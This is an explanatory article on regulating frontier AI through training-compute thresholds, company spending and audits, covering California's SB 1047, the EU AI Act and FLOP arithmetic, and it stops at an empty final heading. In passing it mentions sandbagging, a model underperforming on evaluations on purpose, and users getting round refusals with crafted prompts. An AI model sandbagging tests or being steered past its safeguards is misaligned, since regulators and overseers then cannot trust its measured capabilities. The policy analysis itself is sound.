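# Regulating AI by compute, audits and other observable checkpoints rather than by capability

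## What it means to regulate by what can be observed

Regulation by observable facts ties an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's legal obligations to things an outsider can establish, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, how much it spends on research, or whether an independent auditor has examined its work. The main alternative ties those obligations to what a model can do, such as help an amateur make a weapon. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 singled out AI models by how much computation was used to train them, and the European Union's AI Act did the same a year later. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the Act remains law.

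Rules of this sort mostly concern "frontier" AI, roughly the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The term has no settled definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, risk and computing power, and notes that some people regard the term as hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as systems no more than a year behind the best. An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), used the term for models that might plausibly have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, but acknowledged that binding law would need a much more precise definition. Definitions based on computing power and company size are attempts to provide that precision.

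### From chips to release

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between the processing units of a neural network. During training, the network makes a prediction, an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats across billions or trillions of examples. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model.

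Training adjusts a model through arithmetic. One multiplication or addition of two numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or of a whole computer. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second would be the car's speed.

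Capability is harder to put a number on. It means what a model can do when a competent person prompts it, equips it with tools and gives it time to work. Engineers also speak of performance in a narrow technical sense, the size of a model's prediction errors, and those errors shrink quite smoothly as training compute grows. Capability grows too, but less predictably. While OpenAI was developing its language model GPT-3, the smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and scores rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. (Some researchers think all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates jumps like this one.)

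Suppose a company called Tarn rents 50,000 specialised chips from a cloud provider for 90 days to build a model called Tarn-3. This scale is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run will come to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tarn knows this figure before training starts because it had to budget for it, but it has only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. The provider knows who Tarn is and how much hardware it has booked. An auditor to whom Tarn had already given access could read the plans. The government learns none of this unless a law makes Tarn or the provider report it.

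The long run that follows is pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images and other data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) drew on privacy policies and interviews to show that cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, power consumption and the traffic between machines. From these records, a provider could probably tell that a large training run was under way and estimate how many operations it had used. It could not tell what Tarn was training the model on without direct access to Tarn's code or data. However, several leading developers own their data centres or have close ties to one cloud company, so in their case the provider may not be independent of the developer.

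An auditor could in principle see much more. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance documents and staff. But they report that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. An assessor limited to those would see nothing of Tarn-3 for months.

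After pre-training, Tarn begins post-training, in which it trains the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples and rewards it for good answers, to make it better at particular kinds of work. This usually takes far less compute than pre-training but can change the model a great deal. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that many enhancements applied after pre-training are worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent progress has come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. So the provider may see only a modest addition to Tarn's bill in the weeks when Tarn-3 becomes much more capable.

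Tarn alternates post-training with testing. Some of the tests are capability evaluations, which are structured attempts to find out whether the model can do a specified and usually dangerous task, such as breaking into a protected computer network. Tarn holds the results, and the provider cannot even confirm that a particular test took place. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the test. A government would learn the outcome if the law required Tarn to report it, or if Tarn had invited a public testing body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to take part.

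Then, quite possibly before the public has heard of Tarn-3, the company's own engineers start using it, perhaps to write software or to help design its successor. This stage is called internal deployment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know especially little about it. The provider might see the pattern of work on its chips change from training to inference, the computing a finished model does when somebody uses it. It would not know what the engineers were asking for. An auditor could find out from logs and interviews, while a government might not know that the model existed.

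Release changes some of what Tarn and outsiders can observe. If Tarn offers the model through a website or a programming interface and keeps the weights private, anybody can test the product, and Tarn can still see how people use it. If Tarn publishes the weights for download, outsiders can study the model more closely than before, but Tarn sees much less of what they do with it. Outsiders don't automatically learn in either case how much compute the model took or what Tarn's earlier tests found.

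### What brings a company under a rule, and what the rule then demands

Every regulatory rule has a trigger, the condition that brings someone under it, and a duty, what that person must then do. Many AI laws that avoid using capability as a trigger still require companies to test what their models can do. This is consistent because the testing is a duty, but people often confuse duties with triggers and so see a contradiction.

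Bank regulation works the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at the request of the state's governor, notes that American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The regulator uses size to choose which banks' lending to examine closely, even though size does not show whether a bank lends recklessly. Under the EU's AI Act, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and the duties it triggers include evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattack. Tarn would have to run capability evaluations because of the size of its training run, whatever the evaluations found. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes a similar design in Executive Order 14110, under which crossing a compute threshold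 could lead to a demand for the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

The EU Act formally defines its category by capability, but in practice it uses compute to sort models into that category. It covers models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The regulator may also consider other facts, including the number of users.

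Test results can still matter at a later step. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute as an early filter for models that deserve a closer look, and capability as a key trigger for extra safety measures. Tarn's 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would trigger testing, and an alarming result would trigger further measures, such as stronger security. The filter isn't enough on its own because compute is a crude measure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes it as only a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk.

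A trigger can sit in four places, and an invented rule for each shows how differently they would treat Tarn.

- **Inputs.** "Anyone who plans to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model must notify the government before starting." Tarn can work out from its own budget that the rule applies, and the cloud provider's records offer a check on its arithmetic.
- **The company.** "Any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research last year must publish a safety policy." The figure comes from the sample statute that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, drafted. The rule would apply whether or not Tarn trained a large model that year.
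- **Model capability.** "Any developer whose model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent must keep the weights in a facility that meets a government security standard." Tarn cannot be sure that the rule applies until it has trained the model and tested it competently.
- **Use.** "Any hospital that uses a model to rank patients for surgery must have a doctor review each ranking." This rule binds the hospital, and Tarn may never hear of it. Some people would regulate AI mainly in this way, a rival position with its own arguments.

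The literature classifies triggers in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a compute threshold "model-based" because they treat training compute as a property of the model, while *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the same threshold under costs. The report also has a category for impact, which covers how many people use a product and what they use it for. The duties can also extend beyond what the trigger measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a statute in which training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring a developer's wider conduct under regulation, including matters such as staff vetting that have little to do with that model.

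The four rules differ most in when a company can tell whether they apply. A company can estimate training compute before it trains and knows last year's spending from its accounts, but it learns about capabilities only once there is a model to test, and about wider impact only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues that a law can hardly impose a duty on an early stage of development if the company discovers only later that the law applied. For example, a rule about how Tarn must select its training data would be useless if the trigger were the number of users, which is known only after release.

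It also matters who can check whether a rule applies. The report cites earlier AI rules in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, as a warning that such rules may produce very little compliance. Compute is not automatically easier for outsiders to check than capability. An outsider with access to a finished model can rerun a capability test, while confirming a compute figure may require someone to monitor the data centre. But a compute figure exists before the model does, and a checker can confirm it without deciding what counts as dangerous.

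### Observables and bottlenecks

An observable is a fact about AI development that an outsider can establish without first knowing what the model can do. Training compute qualifies, given access to the right records, and so does a company's revenue. A bottleneck is a point that every developer of a given kind must pass. Observables concern what outsiders can know and bottlenecks concern control, and either can exist without the other. Tarn's revenue is an observable but not a bottleneck, because earning revenue is not a necessary step in building a model. A huge pre-training run has been a bottleneck for anybody building a leading model from scratch, but outsiders may not know about it if it takes place in the company's own data centre and no law requires a report.

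Some bottlenecks are natural because they follow from technology and economics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and few organisations can assemble the money and the chips. Natural bottlenecks can widen without anyone deciding to widen them. The same report describes methods for spreading a training run over several data centres, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Both have made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it does not by itself remove the bottleneck to developing the most capable models.

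Other bottlenecks exist because a law creates them. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that nobody should train a model above a compute threshold without authorisation from a regulator, which would base its decision on a document describing the model's architecture, its training data and where the developer plans to deploy it. Nothing in the technology makes Tarn stop at that threshold, so the requirement works only where the law applies and somebody enforces it. Tying the requirement to a natural bottleneck can strengthen it. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could refuse to supply compute for a very large training run until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

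These distinctions are easy to state and easy to misapply, so it is worth trying them on some ordinary events.

Suppose Tarn orders 50,000 chips instead of renting them. The order is an observable, since the seller has a record of it and the law could require the seller to share that record. But it is weak evidence of a frontier training run, because the same chips can be used for graphics, scientific computing or running an existing model. The order is also not a bottleneck. Every frontier developer needs a great many chips but can rent them, and a rule triggered only by chip orders would have missed Tarn when it was renting. The natural bottleneck is access to a large cluster of chips, however the developer obtains it.

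A published safety policy states how a company will test its models and what it will do about the results. Outsiders can easily read the policy, but they usually can't see whether the company follows it. The policy isn't a bottleneck either, because a company without one can still train and release models unless a law forbids it. It would also be a bad trigger for extra obligations, since companies could avoid them by publishing nothing. A policy works much better as a requirement, with some other fact, such as spending or compute, determining which companies must publish one.

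A mandatory audit is a duty that can also become an observable and a bottleneck. Once Tarn has been audited, outsiders can establish that the audit took place and who carried it out. That makes the completed audit an observable, even though the auditor may have examined the model's capabilities and some findings may stay confidential. Whether the audit is also a bottleneck depends on how the law is written. If Tarn may not release a model until an auditor has reported, every release has to pass through an audit. If the law only requires one audit a year, Tarn can release a model in March and be audited in November. Even the stricter rule does not cover internal deployment. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's internal use of its models because a model can cause harm without being released.

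## Why capability is hard to write into law

People who worry about AI mostly worry about what a model could do, so regulating capability seems natural. The case for attaching legal duties to compute, company size or audits instead depends on six premises.

1. Nobody knows before training what a model will be able to do, and after training its developer knows only part of it.
2. A rule written in terms of capability will therefore be vague or will apply too late.
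3. Some observable facts track danger well enough to select which developers to examine.
4. Outsiders can verify those facts.
5. The duties that a law attaches to those facts reduce harm.
6. A government can legitimately impose the duties before any harm has occurred.

The argument depends on all six premises. Someone could accept the premises about capability and still think that compute makes a worse trigger, or that governments should wait for harm. Later sections test premises 3 to 6. The premises about capability come first because, if they are wrong, there is little reason to settle for a substitute.

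### What a developer knows about its own model

*Frontier AI Regulation* uses the term "unexpected capabilities problem" for two kinds of ignorance. One is not knowing before training which skills a model will have, because particular skills can appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. The paper also cites unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The dispute over how real these jumps are matters less here because, even if every skill improved smoothly, Tarn would still have to guess which skills to measure and how much of each was dangerous.

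The other kind of ignorance remains after the model is built. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and people keep finding ways to improve its performance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a question can improve a model's answers without changing its weights. A model with a calculator, a search engine and a few examples of how to use them does much better than the same model alone. Customers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) to make it better at a chosen task. Unexpected behavior can take years to appear. Long after OpenAI released GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.

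A test of Tarn-3 in March measures what the model can do with the prompts and tools available at the time. With new prompts and tools, its capabilities may be quite different by December, even if its weights haven't changed.

These examples date from 2023 or earlier, but later developments point the same way. In *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay on AI policy, Leicht cites the sudden gains from letting models think for longer before answering. He argues that nobody could have foreseen that shift by watching where publicly traceable compute was going.

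Developers can predict some things about a new model. If Tarn plans a model weaker in every respect than one that people have used for two years without trouble, it can be fairly confident that the new model won't be dangerous either. Developers can predict least about models meant to surpass everything before them, which are the models that frontier regulation is about.

### Drafting the rule

Suppose a legislature enacts this rule: "No developer may release a model that can materially assist a biological attack." Few people would object to the aim, but Tarn's lawyers would struggle to tell the company whether it could release Tarn-3.

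Anyone applying a capability rule would need to know what the model's help is compared with, since libraries and search engines already help a would-be attacker a little. Some fairly ordinary models might break the rule if the baseline is a world without AI. If the baseline is everything already available, including rival models, the first company to release a dangerous model breaks the law but the second may not, because by then its model adds nothing.

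How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. An explanation of a laboratory technique may be worthless to an expert who already knows it, decisive for a biology student, and useless to someone with no laboratory experience. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives the example of a model that allows a non-expert to design and synthesise a new weapon. Writing "non-expert" into the rule would make it clearer, but it would then not cover a model that helps only trained virologists.

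A capability rule also has to specify whether a model's safeguards count. Tarn-3 as sold might refuse every question about pathogens while the knowledge stays in its weights, and users have often found prompts that get round such refusals. If the rule applies to the model with its refusals in place, Tarn-3 is legal until somebody finds the right prompt. Applying it to the model without them gives Tarn no credit for good safeguards.

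Even if the legislature settled all this, someone would have to prove whether a given model is dangerous. Testers can't stage a biological attack, so they use milder tests, such as written questions or harmless laboratory work, and infer from the results how much the model would help in a real attack. A low score shows only that these testers failed to get dangerous help with the prompts and tools they used. The government may struggle to prove that a model is dangerous before an attack happens, but if Tarn must instead prove that its model is safe, it may never be able to release a very capable one.

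A legislature could leave these questions to a panel of experts, or it could name a test and a pass mark. Leicht thinks neither works when a law's duties depend on future capabilities. If a panel decides, companies can't tell whether the law applies to them. If the law names a test, they know exactly what to aim for, and a developer might even make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

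A capability rule also tends to take effect late, because regulators need a model to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that tying scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct than tying it to compute, but objects that by the time a model can be tested, someone may already have stolen it or done harm with it. Weights can leak quickly. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

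Some capabilities, though, are much easier to specify than "materially assist a biological attack". In one experiment described in *Frontier AI Regulation*, researchers had a drug-discovery system look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A law against building such a system for that purpose would be fairly easy to write, because the builder intends the harm or can foresee it. The paper recommends targeted rules for narrow models like this one. Developers of general-purpose models also set capability thresholds for themselves. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies that call for extra safety measures when models reach specified capabilities.

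This reply answers the objection about vagueness, at least for some dangers. A company can also revise its own threshold when a test turns out to be poor, which a legislature can't do quickly. But a narrow rule covers little, and making it precise doesn't solve the problem of timing. Waiting for a finished model may be acceptable in a rule about release, but it is a bad way to decide whether Tarn must protect the weights from theft during training.

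### California's SB 1047

California legislators faced these problems in 2024, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The original text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had both a compute trigger and a capability trigger. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare leading models. Another clause covered models that scored lower on a specific benchmark but were "of otherwise similar general capability".

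Before training a covered model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one. The bill defined a hazardous capability as the ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly harder without a covered model. These harms included a mass-casualty weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

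That definition settled some of the questions Tarn's lawyers would ask. It compared the model with a world without covered models, so a company could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. A capability counted even if outside experts had to fine-tune or modify the model to bring it out. But the bill did not specify how skilled the attacker had to be, or how much time and money the experts could spend.

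The bill handled timing more cleverly. A developer could declare a model safe in advance by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model already declared safe, or than a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities. A developer that could not rule out danger had to secure the model, prepare a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol before training began, and test the model afterwards. Because uncertainty about capability was enough to require precautions before training, the bill answered the objection that capability rules come too late, although it relied on developers to forecast honestly and competently. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March version, a developer that made a mistake in good faith would still count as compliant if it reported the error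 within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

In June, Wiener removed the clause about similar performance and added a cost test. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a fear that the clause would gradually come to cover smaller models, including some that did worse on any given benchmark. Wiener said he was not looking to cover startups, according to Transformer's news report *Wiener*. The blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called the June revision a "big change" that severely weakened the bill, because a model used to be covered if it met either the compute test or the performance test, and now it had to exceed both the compute and cost figures.

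The final version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, archived by AGORA (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers were to estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

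Tarn could have applied this test with simple arithmetic. Its run uses 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $216 million, and because it also uses 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, Tarn-3 would be covered. But if the price fell below about 93 cents an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and Tarn-3 would be exempt, even though it would be just as capable.

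The scope of both versions of the definition would have changed over time, in opposite directions. The original clause might have covered more and more developers, because better training methods let smaller models match a fixed standard of performance. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so the final test would have exempted increasingly large models. The bill allowed a state agency to change the compute figure from 2027. But only the legislature could change the cost figure, apart from adjustments for inflation (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024).

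The bill still required developers to assess capability. Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and could not go ahead if the risk was unreasonable. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other public sources. The uncertainties about comparison, skill and safeguards therefore remained, but only a few large developers would have had to deal with them, and they would have known in advance that the law covered them. Judges also have long experience of deciding what counts as reasonable care, which makes vagueness about that standard easier to manage than uncertainty about whom the law covers.

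The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's trigger. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted a framework based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

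The complaint about smaller models is a fair criticism of the final bill, but the legislature had narrowed the bill partly because other people feared it would cover those models, and no trigger could have satisfied both groups. Even the original clause would probably have missed a small model that was good only at designing toxins, because its general capability would not have been similar to a leading model's. A narrow rule of the kind *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends would deal with that model better than any version of SB 1047.

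Newsom's point about high-risk settings applies better to hospitals and courts, which a regulator can find and inspect, than to criminals, who don't disclose what they are using a model for. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that rules about use let companies develop unsafe systems, and that there is then no way to enforce the restrictions on users.

### When a proxy and its aim separate

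SB 1047's numbers were legal proxies, meaning facts that a law uses in place of what lawmakers care about because they are easier to establish. From 1696, England taxed houses partly by how many windows they had. An assessor could count windows from the street without asking about the owner's income, and rich people tended to have more of them. But the tax also fell on crowded buildings full of poor tenants, and it missed rich people who lived modestly. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it catches cases it shouldn't, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it should catch. Newsom argued that SB 1047 had both faults because it burdened harmless uses of large models and missed dangerous small ones.

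A proxy that works at first can also become less accurate. Sometimes circumstances change, as when the price of computing falls. Leicht argues that SB 1047's compute threshold would no longer have reliably identified the frontier by mid-2025, because developers had begun to get more from computation after pre-training. People also change their behaviour to avoid the rule. English homeowners bricked up windows to lower their window tax, which made them no poorer. Under SB 1047, a developer could similarly have kept spending on a fine-tuning run just below the $10 million threshold. The more burdensome a rule is, the more the people it covers gain by changing the proxy without changing what it is meant to track.

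Newsom's alternative was to look at a system's "actual risks" regardless of its size. Some industries come close to regulating risk directly. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But they consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable and advise against basing decisions on them alone. Capability is easier to measure than risk, but it is a proxy too, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. A capability rule can therefore cover models that pose little risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they consider only whether a model could cause harm and not how likely that is.

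Every available trigger is a proxy, so the harm from a mistake depends on what the law requires when a model crosses the threshold. If Tarn must test a safe model because it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the mistake wastes some of Tarn's time and money, whereas a ban on training it could deprive the public of a useful product. Compute therefore works better as the early filter that Koessler and colleagues recommend than as a test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. Using it as a filter reduces the damage from over-inclusion, but nobody has a duty to examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

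## Training compute as a legal threshold

A developer can estimate how much compute a language model will take from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it will train on. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, nearly all of them weights. Tokens are the words and fragments of words into which the developer cuts its training text. The usual formula is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

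C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Working back from the error to work out how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, for a total of six per parameter per token.

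In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1. It trained the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to the Austrian regulator RTR. This total is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of the 10²⁶ that American states use.

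The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models send each token through only a small part of the network, and for these N should be the number of parameters used per token. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters, used 37 billion of them per token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With N as 37 billion, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Mistakenly using 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the threshold.

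A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a second formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. If Tarn's 50,000 chips each have a top speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second and reach 40% of it, 90 days of training comes to the 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in Tarn's budget. Tarn would cross the EU threshold on the sixth day of training and the American one on the 58th.

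The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of up to 30%. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the margin could decide whether a model near the threshold counts as above it. The margin doesn't affect Tarn, which took sixteen times the threshold.

### The thresholds

| Place | Training compute | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "high-impact capabilities", and the developer may contest this |
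| California, New York, Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | The model counts as a frontier model |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | One of several conditions for "high-performance AI" |

The European Commission's *Article 51* places general-purpose models that the EU presumes to have high-impact capabilities in the Act's strictest class, models with "systemic risk". The guidelines define high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can try to show that it falls short of this level, for instance with benchmark results. The developer can't argue that the model has good safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of what the law already requires of such models. The developer must comply with the requirements while the Commission considers its argument.

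The definition refers to the most advanced models, so the capability needed to meet it rises as they improve. A company releasing a model as capable as Llama 3.1 in late 2026 would have a much better case for being excluded from the class than in 2024, despite using the same compute.

A model below 10²⁵ FLOP still belongs to the class automatically if its capabilities match those of the leading models. The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII of the Act, using criteria that include the size of its dataset and its number of registered users, as Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* explains. But under the guidelines, only the compute tests require a developer to notify the Commission. The developer of a small model that is as capable as the leading ones therefore has the full set of duties but does not have to report the model.

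The Commission uses a second, much lower figure to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The test is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. A model that meets this test can still fall outside the rules if it does only one job, such as a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 has no procedure like the EU's for arguing that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies whose revenue also exceeds a set amount. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

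South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry set the threshold for high-performance AI at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* says the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. These extra conditions spare harmless large models, but they also bring back some of the uncertainty about coverage that a compute threshold was supposed to remove.

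### What goes into the total

A compute threshold is clear only if the rule for counting compute is clear. The EU AI Act covers "cumulative" compute. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, and its guidelines give examples.

| Counts towards the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
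| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that anyone can obtain |
| Training any other model whose weights the developer builds in | Training a "teacher" model for distillation |
| Any other computing that directly adjusts the model's parameters | Training a separate model that scores answers, and experiments that only teach the engineers something |

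Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. If Tarn has a model write 100 practice problems and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten.

The Commission's rules are less clear about how to count reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Computing used to adjust the weights plainly counts, but computing used to train a separate scoring model doesn't. Generating the attempts can take a great deal of computing. The Commission's list doesn't mention this step, but the general rule seems to cover it because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. California's statute explicitly includes fine-tuning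 and reinforcement learning in the total.

The treatment of distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a rival, with Tarn's permission, has Tarn-3 write a trillion tokens of worked answers. If Tarn-3 has a trillion parameters, all of them active, this takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since producing text needs only the two forward operations per parameter for each token. The rival then trains a 20-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the worked answers, which takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 3.2 × 10²⁴, about a third of the EU threshold, even though the small model learned from one that took fifty times as much compute. The answer might change if Tarn made the small model itself, because the Commission treats whatever a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model throughout its life. It is not obvious how that fits with leaving out the teacher's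 training compute.

Under a separate rule, a company that modifies another company's model, such as a customer fine-tuning Tarn-3, becomes legally responsible for the result, as a "provider", if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Tarn-3 took 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so its limit is 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than almost any customer would use. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the limit. It chose a relative limit to treat large and small models equally, because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than retraining a small one.

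Oddly, the rule makes the customer's limit depend on what Tarn discloses. If Tarn keeps its compute figure secret and the customer can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a sixteenth of the limit the customer would have for the same work if Tarn had disclosed the figure.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advise regulators to count only pre-training compute. They note that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting would be a nuisance. This advice was sensible when post-training used little compute, but it is weaker now that developers get much of their progress from large amounts of reinforcement learning. A rule that ignored post-training would encourage developers to move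 even more compute into it.

### The case for compute as a first filter

An exact count of training compute may still be a poor measure of risk. Heim and Koessler's case for compute rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and their failures also do more harm because more people come to rely on them. Each of these steps is only a tendency.

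Heim and Koessler still prefer compute to the alternatives for deciding which models deserve a closer look, partly because developers know the figure early, cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets, and few small companies can afford enough compute to reach the threshold. They would let a threshold trigger notification, testing and risk assessment. They would also let it trigger precautions, provided that the developer could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary.

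Computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, which scored lower on standard benchmarks than an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 released the following year.

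Comparing the two models by parameters exaggerates the gain in efficiency. Falcon trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the small Llama on about 15 trillion, so by the formula they took 3.8 × 10²⁴ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP respectively. The small Llama, which was the better model, had 4% of Falcon's parameters but used 19% of its compute. A fivefold reduction in compute in under a year is still large enough to be a problem for anyone who wants to set a fixed threshold in law.

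Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for further tests that can clear any harmless ones. This does not solve the problem of dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

Regulators can catch some of the models that a general threshold misses by setting lower thresholds for particular fields. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general figure. A specialised protein-design model might therefore have come under the order even though it was far smaller than a leading chatbot. But the regulator has to know in advance which fields are dangerous.

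Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed the spending trigger described in the first section, argues that a threshold on a single model ties the law to one way of making models, and that the industry has already started to move on to reinforcement learning and longer computation when models are used. He also argues that much of what can go wrong depends on the company, such as how it protects its weights, and has little to do with the size of one training run. His objection is strongest against laws that use compute as their only trigger. The EU's power to designate models partly addresses it, at least in principle.

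### Ways around the threshold

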